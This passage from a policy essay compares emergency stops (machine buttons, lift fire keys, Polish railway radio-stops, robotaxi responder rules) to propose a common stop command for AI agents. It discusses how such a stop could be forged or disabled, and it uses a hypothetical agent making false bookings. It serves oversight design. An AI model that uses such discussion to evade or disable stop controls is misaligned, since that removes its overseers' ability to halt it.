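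This is a control standard, but makers can still choose the handle's shape as long as a hand can open the door without electricity. In October 2026, the Chinese regulator also drafted rules on how makers must prove their designs are safe. Potter reported in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that partly recessed handles could stay if they worked mechanically and left a space of at least 2.4 by 0.8 inches for the hand. Makers of models already on sale would have until 1 July 2027 to submit extra safety documents.

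Cars already on the road are getting a cheaper remedy. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced China's largest recall ever, covering about 4.3 million vehicles, including 2.98 million from Tesla and about 390,000 from Xiaomi. Li and Park report that the makers will add labels identifying the emergency releases, and that most will also update the cars' software. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a collision.

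The open window is probably more useful than the label to someone outside, who can reach in without reading anything. But unlike a mechanical handle, the window works only if the car detects the crash and has enough power left to move the glass.

The battery and the door need different standards largely because different people handle them. Trained crews disconnect batteries, and they bring tools and a phone or tablet to open the sheet. The first person at a car door may be a passer-by with no training and only a minute or two before the fire reaches the driver. Requiring a handle that works by hand also restricts makers' designs less than requiring every battery and cable to be in the same place. When dealing with an AI agent, E is more like the passer-by than the firefighter, though E faces a few weeks of empty tables rather than a burning car and so has more time to read instructions.

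The United States is moving more slowly than China. In July 2026, NHTSA refused to open a defect investigation into the 2022 Model 3 but agreed to consider a new rule on door releases for all makers. Kovac reports that the petition for the rule asked for releases that are "intuitively obvious" to occupants on all cars sold from 2030. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety thought that date unlikely and noted that other vehicle-safety rules had taken up to 15 years.

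Congress could speed this up. In May, a House committee advanced a bill that would make NHTSA require mechanical releases in cars with electronic latches, but only on the inside. Such a law might have helped the owner who climbed out of the Model 3, but the passers-by at the burning Xiaomi would still have had no way to open the door. A United Nations body that drafts international vehicle rules is working on a standard that covers both sides of the door, as China's standard does.

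## Emergency stop buttons on machines

When a worker's sleeve catches in a conveyor, there is very little time to stop it, and the nearest person may never have used that conveyor. ISO 13850 sets a common standard for emergency stops on nearly every kind of machine, so someone who knows the button on a lathe can also stop another maker's bottling line.

### The same action on every machine

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a danger. An early edition of ISO's standard (1996) already contained this definition, which covered damage to the machine or to work in progress as well as danger to people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the stop to work at all times and override all the machine's other functions without impairing other protective measures. For example, the emergency stop on a crane with a lifting magnet must not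 make the magnet drop its load.

An emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background. It can also be a wire, rope, bar, handle or foot pedal, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A long conveyor often has a cord beside it that a worker can pull from any point.

American and international standards often differ on colours, but In Compliance Magazine found that both reserve red on yellow for emergency stops. Under the American standard, NFPA 79, a machine maker therefore can't use those colours for a button that rejects faulty parts. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, quotes a clause of ISO 13850 under which neither the emergency stop button nor its background should carry text or symbols.

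The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. According to Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, the reset alone must not start a dangerous movement, since somebody's hand may still be inside. A stop for AI agents would need a similar rule, because server software often restarts a program automatically after it ends.

ISO 13850 excludes hand-held tools, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protection, which are still needed because a stop cannot undo an injury that has already happened.

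### What happens after the button

Machines do not all stop in the same way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to its moving parts at once | A small conveyor, which friction stops almost immediately |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | A large centrifuge, whose drum could spin for minutes if the power went first |
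| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | A machine tool that holds its position between two cuts |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which cut power, because a machine that still has power could move again through a fault. The designer chooses whichever is safer for that machine. The person who presses the button doesn't need to know which was chosen, and this makes the standard workable across so many makers. It specifies the user's action and the result but leaves the braking to the machine's designer.

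A category 0 stop would end B's travel agent mid-task, perhaps after it had cancelled a tour group's old hotel but before it had booked the new one. A category 1 stop would withdraw the agent's passwords only after letting it complete or undo that one change. A category 2 stop would pause the agent with its logins intact. That may be enough while B checks a suspicious booking, but it would be a poor emergency stop for an agent that might start again by itself.

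### When the stop does the damage

A sudden halt can throw escalator riders down the stairs, so engineers use a gentler "glide stop" for routine halts. Perez, citing a 1989 newspaper report, describes one on Washington's escalators that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button acts at once and can injure people. London's railway byelaws make pressing it without need an offence, punishable by a fine.

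When anyone can stop a machine, it can be hard to find out who pressed the button, and it may be impossible to trace responsibility afterwards. Perez illustrates this with a 1997 case against the department store Saks, in which a Maryland court refused to infer that the store was to blame for a rider's injury on an escalator. With agents, there could at least be a record of who sent a stop command.

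A process plant can't have a button that just cuts the power, because the running equipment keeps heat and pressure under control. Engineers instead decide in advance what the safe state is and how to reach it. For a reactor in which two chemicals give off heat as they combine, the safe state might be a cool, dilute mixture with no more of either chemical coming in. Operators would close the feed but keep the cooling water and stirrer running until the temperature had fallen. If they stopped everything at once, the chemicals already in the tank would keep heating up.

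The plant also needs to reach its safe state when nobody can act. Sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when, for example, the pressure crosses a set limit. Designers commonly fit the valves with springs so that a loss of power closes the feed valve and opens the cooling valve. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case the automatic shutdown fails.

These layers can still fail. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut down the plant. A common stop command for AI agents would be a similarly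 attractive target, because disabling it would remove the protection from many vendors' agents at once.

In the worst example in Perez's account, outsiders followed the instructions when they stopped a machine. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people.

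The firefighters could see that the engine was burning but not that it was holding the train in place. E would not be able to see what else depends on B's agent either. After Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian regulator focused on the condition in which crews leave a stopped train. Among other things, it prohibited them from leaving a locomotive unattended on main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

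### Two accidents at Davis station

People may not use a stop even when it is simple and open to everyone. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, in the Boston suburb of Somerville. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that his coat caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck as he struggled to get out of it.

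About 12 people walked past McCluskey before someone called 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez adds that two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. A transit employee was the first to press the escalator's stop button, at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall. McCluskey died ten days later.

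The button had the marking and signs that the law requires. The two people who pulled at McCluskey evidently wanted to help, so they probably overlooked the button or didn't realise they could use it.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then began a campaign to remind riders that they can stop an escalator. On 31 July, a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in it. WHDH (2026) reported that the person ahead of her hit the stop button and that she escaped with a hand injury. According to Perez, the escalator stopped within about two minutes.

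The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are weak evidence. The second woman had another rider just in front of her. News of McCluskey's death, with the video, had also been spreading for weeks, and more people may have learned about the button from it than from the MBTA's own messages. In June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone's loose clothing, and the person got out unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

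Riders had also pressed the button long before the campaign. NBC10 Boston describes a 2011 escalator failure in which people ended up piled on top of one another and somebody hit the emergency stop.

Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because officials feared that publicity would encourage pranksters, who could make riders fall. In 1989, after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider to death, the officials ordered prominent signs. Their fear of pranks was reasonable, but they were weighing falls against a death that a bystander might have prevented.

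So a uniform button with a sign does not guarantee that anyone will press it. We can't learn from the Boston cases how much a better sign or a campaign would add on its own, because the MBTA did not try them separately. We also can't learn much about training, since the riders had none. Staff are trained, but they have to be close by to help, and at Davis the employee arrived after more than twenty minutes.

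A factory can show each new worker where the emergency stop button is and have them press it, but nobody can train everyone an AI agent might affect in this way. E would most likely learn that a stop command exists only after the false bookings had started, so D would have to show the command on the screen where E reads the reservations.

### Makers in Europe, employers in the United States

European law gives ISO 13850 much of its force. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires an emergency stop on most machines. Before selling a machine, the maker must declare that it meets the directive's safety requirements and attach the CE mark. A maker that follows ISO 13850 gets a "presumption of conformity" (ISO, 2015), so authorities accept its emergency stop as lawful unless they have evidence against it. A maker may use another design but must show that it is safe enough. Makers certify most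 machines themselves, and national authorities can order unsafe ones off the market.

A new law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. It applies directly throughout the EU, unlike the directive, which each member state had to write into its own legislation. The regulation keeps the emergency stop and adds requirements for machines that depend on software. Makers must protect safety controls against tampering of the kind used in the Triton attack. The regulation also provides for a human supervisor who can remotely stop vehicles that drive themselves around a warehouse or field. The EU's AI Act also includes a "stop" button for high-risk AI systems.

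In the United States, workplace law applies mainly to the employer who uses a machine, not the company that built it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no general rule that every machine needs an emergency stop, but it requires emergency stop buttons and bars to be red. On the mechanical presses that stamp metal, a red stop control must override every other control. OSHA can inspect a factory and fine the employer, but it is unlikely to penalize a maker that sells a press without that control. NFPA 79, a private standard, binds a maker only if a contract or a local code adopts it.

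For AI agents, a rule based on the European model would require vendors to build in the stop, while the American model would make each deployer responsible for having one. The European model looks better because there are far fewer vendors than deployers, and even a careless deployer, such as a travel agency, would get the stop along with the agent.

Both legal systems place tighter limits on who may stop a whole plant. OSHA's rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals require written emergency shutdown procedures and assign the shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court upheld in 1980, but their refusal does not shut down the plant.

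An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order, and the order must allow the plant to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". Under the Clean Air Act, American environmental regulators can issue an order themselves when going to court is impracticable, and it lasts up to sixty days. In the EU, the Seveso Directive on major chemical accidents requires governments to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

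## Firefighters' lift keys and railway stop signals

A firefighters' lift key can work on every lift in a city, and a radio stop signal can stop every train that receives it, whereas an emergency stop button works on only one machine. The key and the signal let a crew control a machine it has never seen before, but they give the same control to anyone who buys a copy of the key or imitates the signal.

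### Taking over a lift

An ordinary lift goes to whichever floor somebody calls it from, even if that floor is on fire. Since 1973, the American lift code, ASME A17.1, has included a way for firefighters to take control. ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015) explains the method. According to Elevator World's *Elevators for Fire Service Access and Occupant Evacuation*, the method has become more uniform over the years, so that crews can follow one procedure on any make of lift.

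Phase I, the first part, begins when a firefighter turns a key switch in the lobby or a smoke detector goes off. Lifts on their way up stop at or before the next landing, reverse without opening their doors, and return to the lobby. Once a lift has left a landing, its stop switch and door-open button no longer work, so passengers can't interrupt the trip. If the smoke is in the lobby, the lifts go to another floor with a way out to the street. Later smoke alarms don't move them again, because smoke spreads, which makes a second detector a poor guide to where the fire started.

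In Phase II, a firefighter uses the key inside the lift to drive it from floor to floor. The "HOLD" position keeps the lift in place with its doors open while the crew leaves to search. Phase I is a halt that ends in a safe state, and Phase II is an override.

Phase I exempts some lifts that are in use. A lift in hospital service stays under its operator's control, since the operator may be moving a patient. A lift under inspection stays where it is until the person in control releases it, since a mechanic could be working in the shaft. A common stop for AI agents would need similar exceptions, or it could interrupt people who were already dealing with the emergency.

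A standard control can also spread a design mistake to every maker. The 1973 rule required a "BYPASS" position on the switch inside taller lifts, which let a firefighter bring the lift down even if the safety contacts indicated an open door. The next supplement to the code removed it. More than forty years later, ASME was still advising firefighters who found the function on an old lift to recommend that the owner disable it.

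### One key for every lift

A common procedure doesn't help a crew that has the wrong key. The code's 1987 rules let local authorities choose a key for their area, according to Sedgwick County's *Fire Service Key Requirements*. Their choices differ even within one suburban county north of New York City. The City of Mount Vernon requires a Yale No. 255 key for new lifts, while the Town of Yorktown's *Key Lock Box Local Law* requires a Yale No. 2642 or whatever key the lift already had. A crew from either would need a second key to help in the other. The Florida Administrative Code's *Uniform Elevator Keys* (2006) goes some way towards a common key by requiring one master key for each of the state's seven emergency response regions.

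The 2007 edition of A17.1 introduced a single key, the FEO-K1, for all lifts except where a local authority specifies another. Canada's lift code has the same requirement. The rule specifies the key's exact shape so that every lock maker can produce a matching switch. The British Columbia Safety Authority's *Safety Order* (2014) quotes the rule that only lift workers, emergency personnel and lift manufacturers may have the key. Each building must keep its keys where firefighters can easily reach them but the public can't. A later wording, in AEDARSA's *Use of Elevator Security Keys for Construction Use Elevators* (2022), also allows keys for authorised people who check that the firefighters' controls work.

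The code binds building owners only where a government adopts it, and a new edition doesn't automatically require them to change the locks on old lifts. British Columbia ordered owners to convert theirs, gave them almost three years, until the end of 2016, and made it an offence not to comply. Sedgwick County, in Kansas, tied the change to each lift's 2023 safety test. Replacing a common key after a leak would presumably take years as well, and the leaked key would still work on every lift not yet converted.

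### Keys for sale

The limits on possession are easy to get around. Replacement Keys' *FEO K1 Elevator Key*, a page on a British shopping site, offers the key for £9.95, with a discount for buying several. A disclaimer reads: "By purchasing, you confirm your qualifications and permissions."

New York has its own citywide key. In 2012, a New York Post reporter posing as a buyer paid Daniel Ferraris, a retired New Jersey locksmith, $149.95 for a ring of five keys that the city issues to firefighters, electricians and other workers. Fire department sources told the Post that one of them could shut down all the lifts in any building and trap thousands of people on high floors. The same key opened subway entrances, firehouses and boxes that held more keys, according to HuffPost's *Daniel Ferraris, Retired Locksmith, Sells NYC Master Keys On eBay*.

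The danger may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Western Daily Press' *NYC 'firefighter keys' to be removed from sale* (2012) reported that one key "may be" the lift key and that another opened fire alarm boxes the city had phased out. The website Gothamist noted that the Post had not said which keys worked. But Ferraris had bought some of the keys from collectors, so other copies were probably in circulation.

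A fire marshal phoned Ferraris, who stopped selling the keys, and the city began reviewing its procedures for all-access keys, according to Fox News' *Ex-locksmith sold NYC master keys online*. The current New York City Fire Code makes it unlawful to possess a citywide key, with exceptions for ten groups, including building owners, lift contractors, police officers, people who service fire alarms, and locksmiths in the course of their business. So many people need a key partly because the city also uses it for gates and for boxes that hold the keys to buildings.

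The law lets the police act against someone caught with a key, but copied keys still work. With software, each person entitled to stop AI agents could have a separate digital key, and the issuer could cancel a stolen one without replacing the others.

### Why one train's stop affects the next

Signals keep trains on the same track apart by letting only one at a time into each stretch of line. A train that stops unexpectedly delays those behind it and, if the signals fail to warn them, may cause a collision.

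Long before radio, British railways used detonators against this danger. These were small explosive charges that went off when a wheel passed over them. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898. If a train stopped on the line, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless a signal box was nearer, and place charges on the rail. A driver who heard one explode had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as another danger signal.

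Drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators on duty, and an approaching driver couldn't tell who had placed one. The railway accepted this, presumably because a needless stop does much less harm than a collision. As trains became faster, guards had to walk too far to place detonators. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or use a clip on the rails that makes the signalling system show the track as occupied.

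Passengers have never had as much power as the crew. A British law of 1868 required only that they have a way to communicate with the crew. On the London Underground's Central line, anyone may pull the alarm handle, but it applies the emergency brake only if part of the train is at a platform, where a stop is likely to be safe. Otherwise, the train continues to the next station, where it is easier to help people.

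### Holland Park

On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a busy Central line train at Holland Park station in west London. A passenger pulled the alarm as the train was leaving, and the train stopped after about five metres with the front of the first carriage in the tunnel. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happened next.

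When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "fight". On the cab's screen, the driver saw someone on the platform pulling at the doors and thought this person wanted to join the fight. Seven alarms came from different carriages, but the driver, who had trained only for alarms from one carriage, mistook them for a single alarm sounding repeatedly.

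The driver then went to investigate without taking a radio. The passengers could see no staff, heard no general announcement and couldn't open the doors. About 13 people, including at least two children, climbed over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. The controllers could see this on camera but could not reach the driver to explain what was happening.

Just under four minutes after the train stopped, the driver opened the doors that were at the platform. There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury, though the people who climbed out had risked falling onto the track. Another train waited in the tunnel behind, and westbound service stopped for 19 minutes.

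The five metres mattered because, if the whole train had been at the platform, the rules would have required the driver to open the doors before investigating. Part of it was in the tunnel, where passengers who got out could touch a live rail, so the driver had to investigate first. The alarm had worked as intended, but it had stopped the train where its passengers couldn't get out.

RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023, passengers again climbed out of a train that had stopped partly outside a station, this time about 100 of them. According to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), a possible factor was that London Underground had not fully applied and retained the lessons of Holland Park.

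Anyone who used a stop for AI agents would therefore need confirmation that it had worked. If E sent a stop command and saw no response, E might close all online booking and turn away genuine guests, even if B's agent had already stopped.

### The Polish radio stop

Polish railways have a standard "radio-stop" signal that remotely activates trains' emergency brakes. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent it without authority near the north-western city of Szczecin. It stopped or delayed about 20 trains, and traffic resumed a few hours later, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Duo nabbed after Poland railway hacking* (2023).

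On Sunday, false signals halted five passenger trains and a goods train near Białystok, on the other side of the country, according to AP's *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals*. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that the same kind of signal stopped another 25 trains in four regions two days later.

The radio attack that halted Polish trains was relatively simple. Many Polish trains still used unencrypted radio, the security expert Lukasz Olejnik explained in a newspaper article cited in Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*. The radio system had no authentication, so a train braked whether the stop signal came from railway staff or from a stranger imitating it.

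The main harm was delay. After the first night, the company that runs the tracks said passengers were not in danger. But Poland's railways are the main route for military aid to Ukraine, so longer or more frequent stoppages could have had serious consequences.

Some of the broadcasts included the Russian national anthem. A senior official in Poland's special services alleged that the saboteurs were acting in support of Russia, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). A leading cybersecurity website thought the disruption was more likely a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

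Police arrested two men in Białystok on Sunday, aged 24 and 29, and seized radio equipment. The men were accused of sending the signal three times that morning, and the older one was a serving police officer. A court ordered both detained for three months, and the police dismissed the officer on 31 August, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The 25 trains on Tuesday stopped after the arrests, so other people evidently knew how to send the signal too.

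### What a false stop costs

Authentication would have kept strangers from stopping Polish trains, because a train could have ignored any signal from an unregistered radio. But it would then also have ignored a track worker who had just seen a broken rail and was using a borrowed or unregistered handset. Lift keys already cause this problem, because a firefighter from the next town may be entitled to use a lift but have the wrong key.

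How strict the check should be depends largely on how much harm a false stop does. A train that brakes for no reason usually stands on the line and runs late, while a missed warning can end in a collision. That favours letting many people stop trains, even if some of them abuse it. The balance is different for an escalator, where a false stop can injure riders. A false lift recall falls somewhere in between, because it brings the people in the lift safely to the lobby but strands anyone upstairs who can't use the stairs.

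The number of machines that one person can stop also matters. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A prankster has to be on the train to pull the handle, can stop only that train directly, and may have witnesses. The Polish senders could stop several trains from a distance. Someone in another country could stop thousands of AI agents with a forged command.

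An open stop would be less risky if it affected only what the person using it has a stake in. E already has an account with D, so D can check that E runs the restaurant. D could let E suspend any agent's bookings there for a day, but not the agent's bookings elsewhere. If E made a mistake, B's customers might lose a dinner, but the rest of their tour would go ahead.

Overriding an agent should require stronger proof than halting it, since an agent has already handed its administrative privileges to a stranger. The lift code uses the same key for both, so anyone who buys one for £9.95 can send a lift to the lobby and also drive it. For AI agents, halting and overriding could have separate keys. A restaurant owner might hold the key that suspends bookings, while only B, or an authority that had verified the problem, could make the agent cancel them.

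## Robotaxis and emergency crews

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run them in American cities, and a police officer or firefighter who needs one out of the way must follow a different procedure for each company. Robotaxis resemble AI agents more closely than lifts or trains do, because software determines what the car does next and the people who can overrule it are elsewhere.

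### Moving a car with no driver

Suppose a Waymo Jaguar has stopped across the exit of a fire station. According to a bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California, an officer can reach Waymo's support staff by ringing a toll-free number or by getting in and pressing a disengage button on the steering wheel. The officer gives a name and asks the representative to authorise manual mode. An officer using the toll-free number must also give the car's number plate or location.

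Under Waymo's protocol for responders, the remote team confirms that the car will stay where it is, then explains how to disengage the system, disconnect the power or take manual control. An officer can drive the car away only after someone at Waymo allows it.

A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer can't drive it. Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, citing a Washington Post report, describes a 2024 session in which Zoox trained 20 Las Vegas responders. They learned that it is better to pull the car, which weighs nearly 6,000 pounds, than to push it, and that they could not yet switch it off by hand, though Zoox was working on that. The responder guide from Zoox (2025) has sections on deactivating autonomous mode, getting the car off the road and opening its doors.

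Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals either. Under Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, crews first phone the company and ask it to immobilise the car. They must also chock the wheels, as with other electric cars.

Parts of the robotaxi companies' guides for emergency crews are already standardised. Zoox's includes a rescue sheet, and Tesla's has the same chapter headings as the rescue sheets for other electric cars. But the common format was designed for cars with human drivers, and each company has added its own instructions for dealing with the software.

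The instructions also go out of date. In August 2025, Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* directed responders who wanted to keep its cars out of an area to the company's roadside assistance line. By April 2026, the plan had a dedicated number for responders. A crew still using the older version would presumably have taken longer to reach the right person.

Kodiak, which equips driverless lorries, provides a switch for responders in a labelled box on the driver's side of the cab. Anyone who turns it to "OFF" disables the lorry, and flashing amber beacons show that it is immobilised. The switch works without a phone signal or the company's permission, though a thief could presumably use it as easily as a firefighter.

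### Counting blocked fire engines

The early evidence of interference comes mostly from San Francisco. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority asked state regulators to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about robotaxis that had blocked traffic or driven erratically. Some had stood in the road for minutes and others for hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the regulators that her department had recorded 55 cases of interference that year.

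Both records depend on somebody making a report. The transportation authority thought its record covered only a fraction of the stops, since most of the reported ones happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a parked car. The authority was also arguing against Waymo's expansion at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem. The state had no better figures. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, learned about stranded ones from social media and the news.

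In August 2023, regulators allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to operate around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it thought both were too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the middle of the road, but not when someone is under the car. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

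Activists, meanwhile, had found that they could stop a robotaxi without a phone call by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Nobody had designed this as a control, but anyone with a cone could use it, including people who simply wanted robotaxis off the streets.

### When the whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company clear the streets.

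*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, puts the number of stalled vehicles at about 1,500. That may overcount the vehicles, because one car can stop several times. On either figure, dispatchers made only about one call for every fifty stops, and Waymo still couldn't answer every call promptly. The company has since updated its software to handle dark traffic signals better.

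A single car can also cause a long delay. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Cortese's office.

By July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, had seen enough cases to issue a public call to action, in which its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Carrier Management (2026) reported that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency". NHTSA had been cutting regulations for driverless cars, so the letter is unlikely to reflect hostility to the industry.

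Two days later, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis. On 20 June, one of them had driven into thick smoke at a Las Vegas fire before anyone had put out cones, and had stopped inside the scene. A Zoox employee backed it out remotely, and nobody was hurt, according to Quartz (2026).

In November, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic (Woodard 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A phone line is little help in that situation because the car would be past before anyone answered. Police have long been able to stop any make of car immediately with lights, cones and hand signals that every human driver learns. Much of the trouble with robotaxis is that they don't reliably obey these signals, so responders have to fall back on the phone.

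### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California passed a law in 2024, AB 1777, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV added detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). A company that runs cars without drivers now has these duties:

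- It must keep a phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on the road. Someone who knows what the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a voice link that connects a responder beside it to a remote operator, also within 30 seconds.
- If a car has an override that lets someone on the spot move it, police and firefighters must have access to the override and training in its use.
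- When an official orders an area cleared, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

The new rules also require a more detailed version of the interaction plan that the company has had to file since 2018. The plan must explain how to recognise the car, approach it safely, tell whether it is driving itself, immobilise it, disconnect its power and remove it from the road.

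The order to clear an area, which the law calls an emergency geofencing message, is the nearest thing here to a common stop command. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter. If a gas main breaks, for example, the incident commander can describe the area by its address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will last. The message goes to the company, not the cars, so the commander needs to send one to each company operating nearby.

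The company has two minutes to give its instruction, but a car stuck in a queue could take much longer to get out. An official who wants to send such messages must also give notice in advance, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how. A small fire department that has never given notice may therefore be unable to use the system during a fire.

California has since passed a second law, Cortese's SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies don't currently have to send anyone to a stranded car. Under the new law, they must dispatch a technician immediately when an emergency official asks for one. They must also acknowledge, within two minutes,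 an order to clear an area, so the official knows it has arrived.

The penalties differ considerably:

| Breach | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate phone line, voice link or access to an override | July 2026 | The DMV can't renew or expand the company's permit until it certifies that it complies |
| Car enters or stays in a closed area | July 2026 | The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit |
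| Car commits a traffic offence | 2026 | A "notice of noncompliance", with no set penalty |
| Company fails to dispatch a technician | July 2028 | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Car obstructs an emergency for over 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | July 2028 | Up to $10,000 per car |

The DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet, service area or operating hours without withdrawing its permit. It no longer has to rely on the company to agree to limits, as it did with Cruise.

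The notice of noncompliance looks weak. It carries no fine. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to give it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends largely on companies to report their own offences. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, thought the lack of a fine mattered less than what the notices lead to. A ticket for a few hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", he told ABC7 San Francisco in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and he saw some validity in the argument that keeping count of violations could be enough.

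Any count of these stops will depend on what companies have to report. They must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only a car that can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it, in person or remotely. After the December power cut, Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. Read literally, the definition could therefore leave out many of those 1,593 stops, even though the Assembly committee gives the power cut as an example of what the reports are for.

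The 30-minute limit is generous too. The officer at the Redwood City grass fire took about 30 minutes to move the car, so a repeat of that incident in 2028 might not incur the larger penalty. San Francisco may act before then. In July 2026, one of the city's supervisors called for local fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

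### A person on the line instead of a switch

California has standardised how quickly a company must answer and what its paperwork must cover, but not the override control in the car. The override rule applies only to cars that have an override, so a company can avoid it by building a car without one. SB 1246 leaves this gap open. GovBuddy's summary still describes an earlier version that would have let responders steer, brake and move every commercial driverless vehicle by hand. By July, the bill let companies choose between an override and remote staff who could put the car in neutral, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The final law likewise lets remote staff take the place of an override if the car has no manual controls.

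The closest thing to a control standard is the requirement that a remote operator be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A firefighter could make the same requests of any company without knowing how its cars work. However, the law joins the three with "or", so it isn't clear whether a company has to offer all of them.

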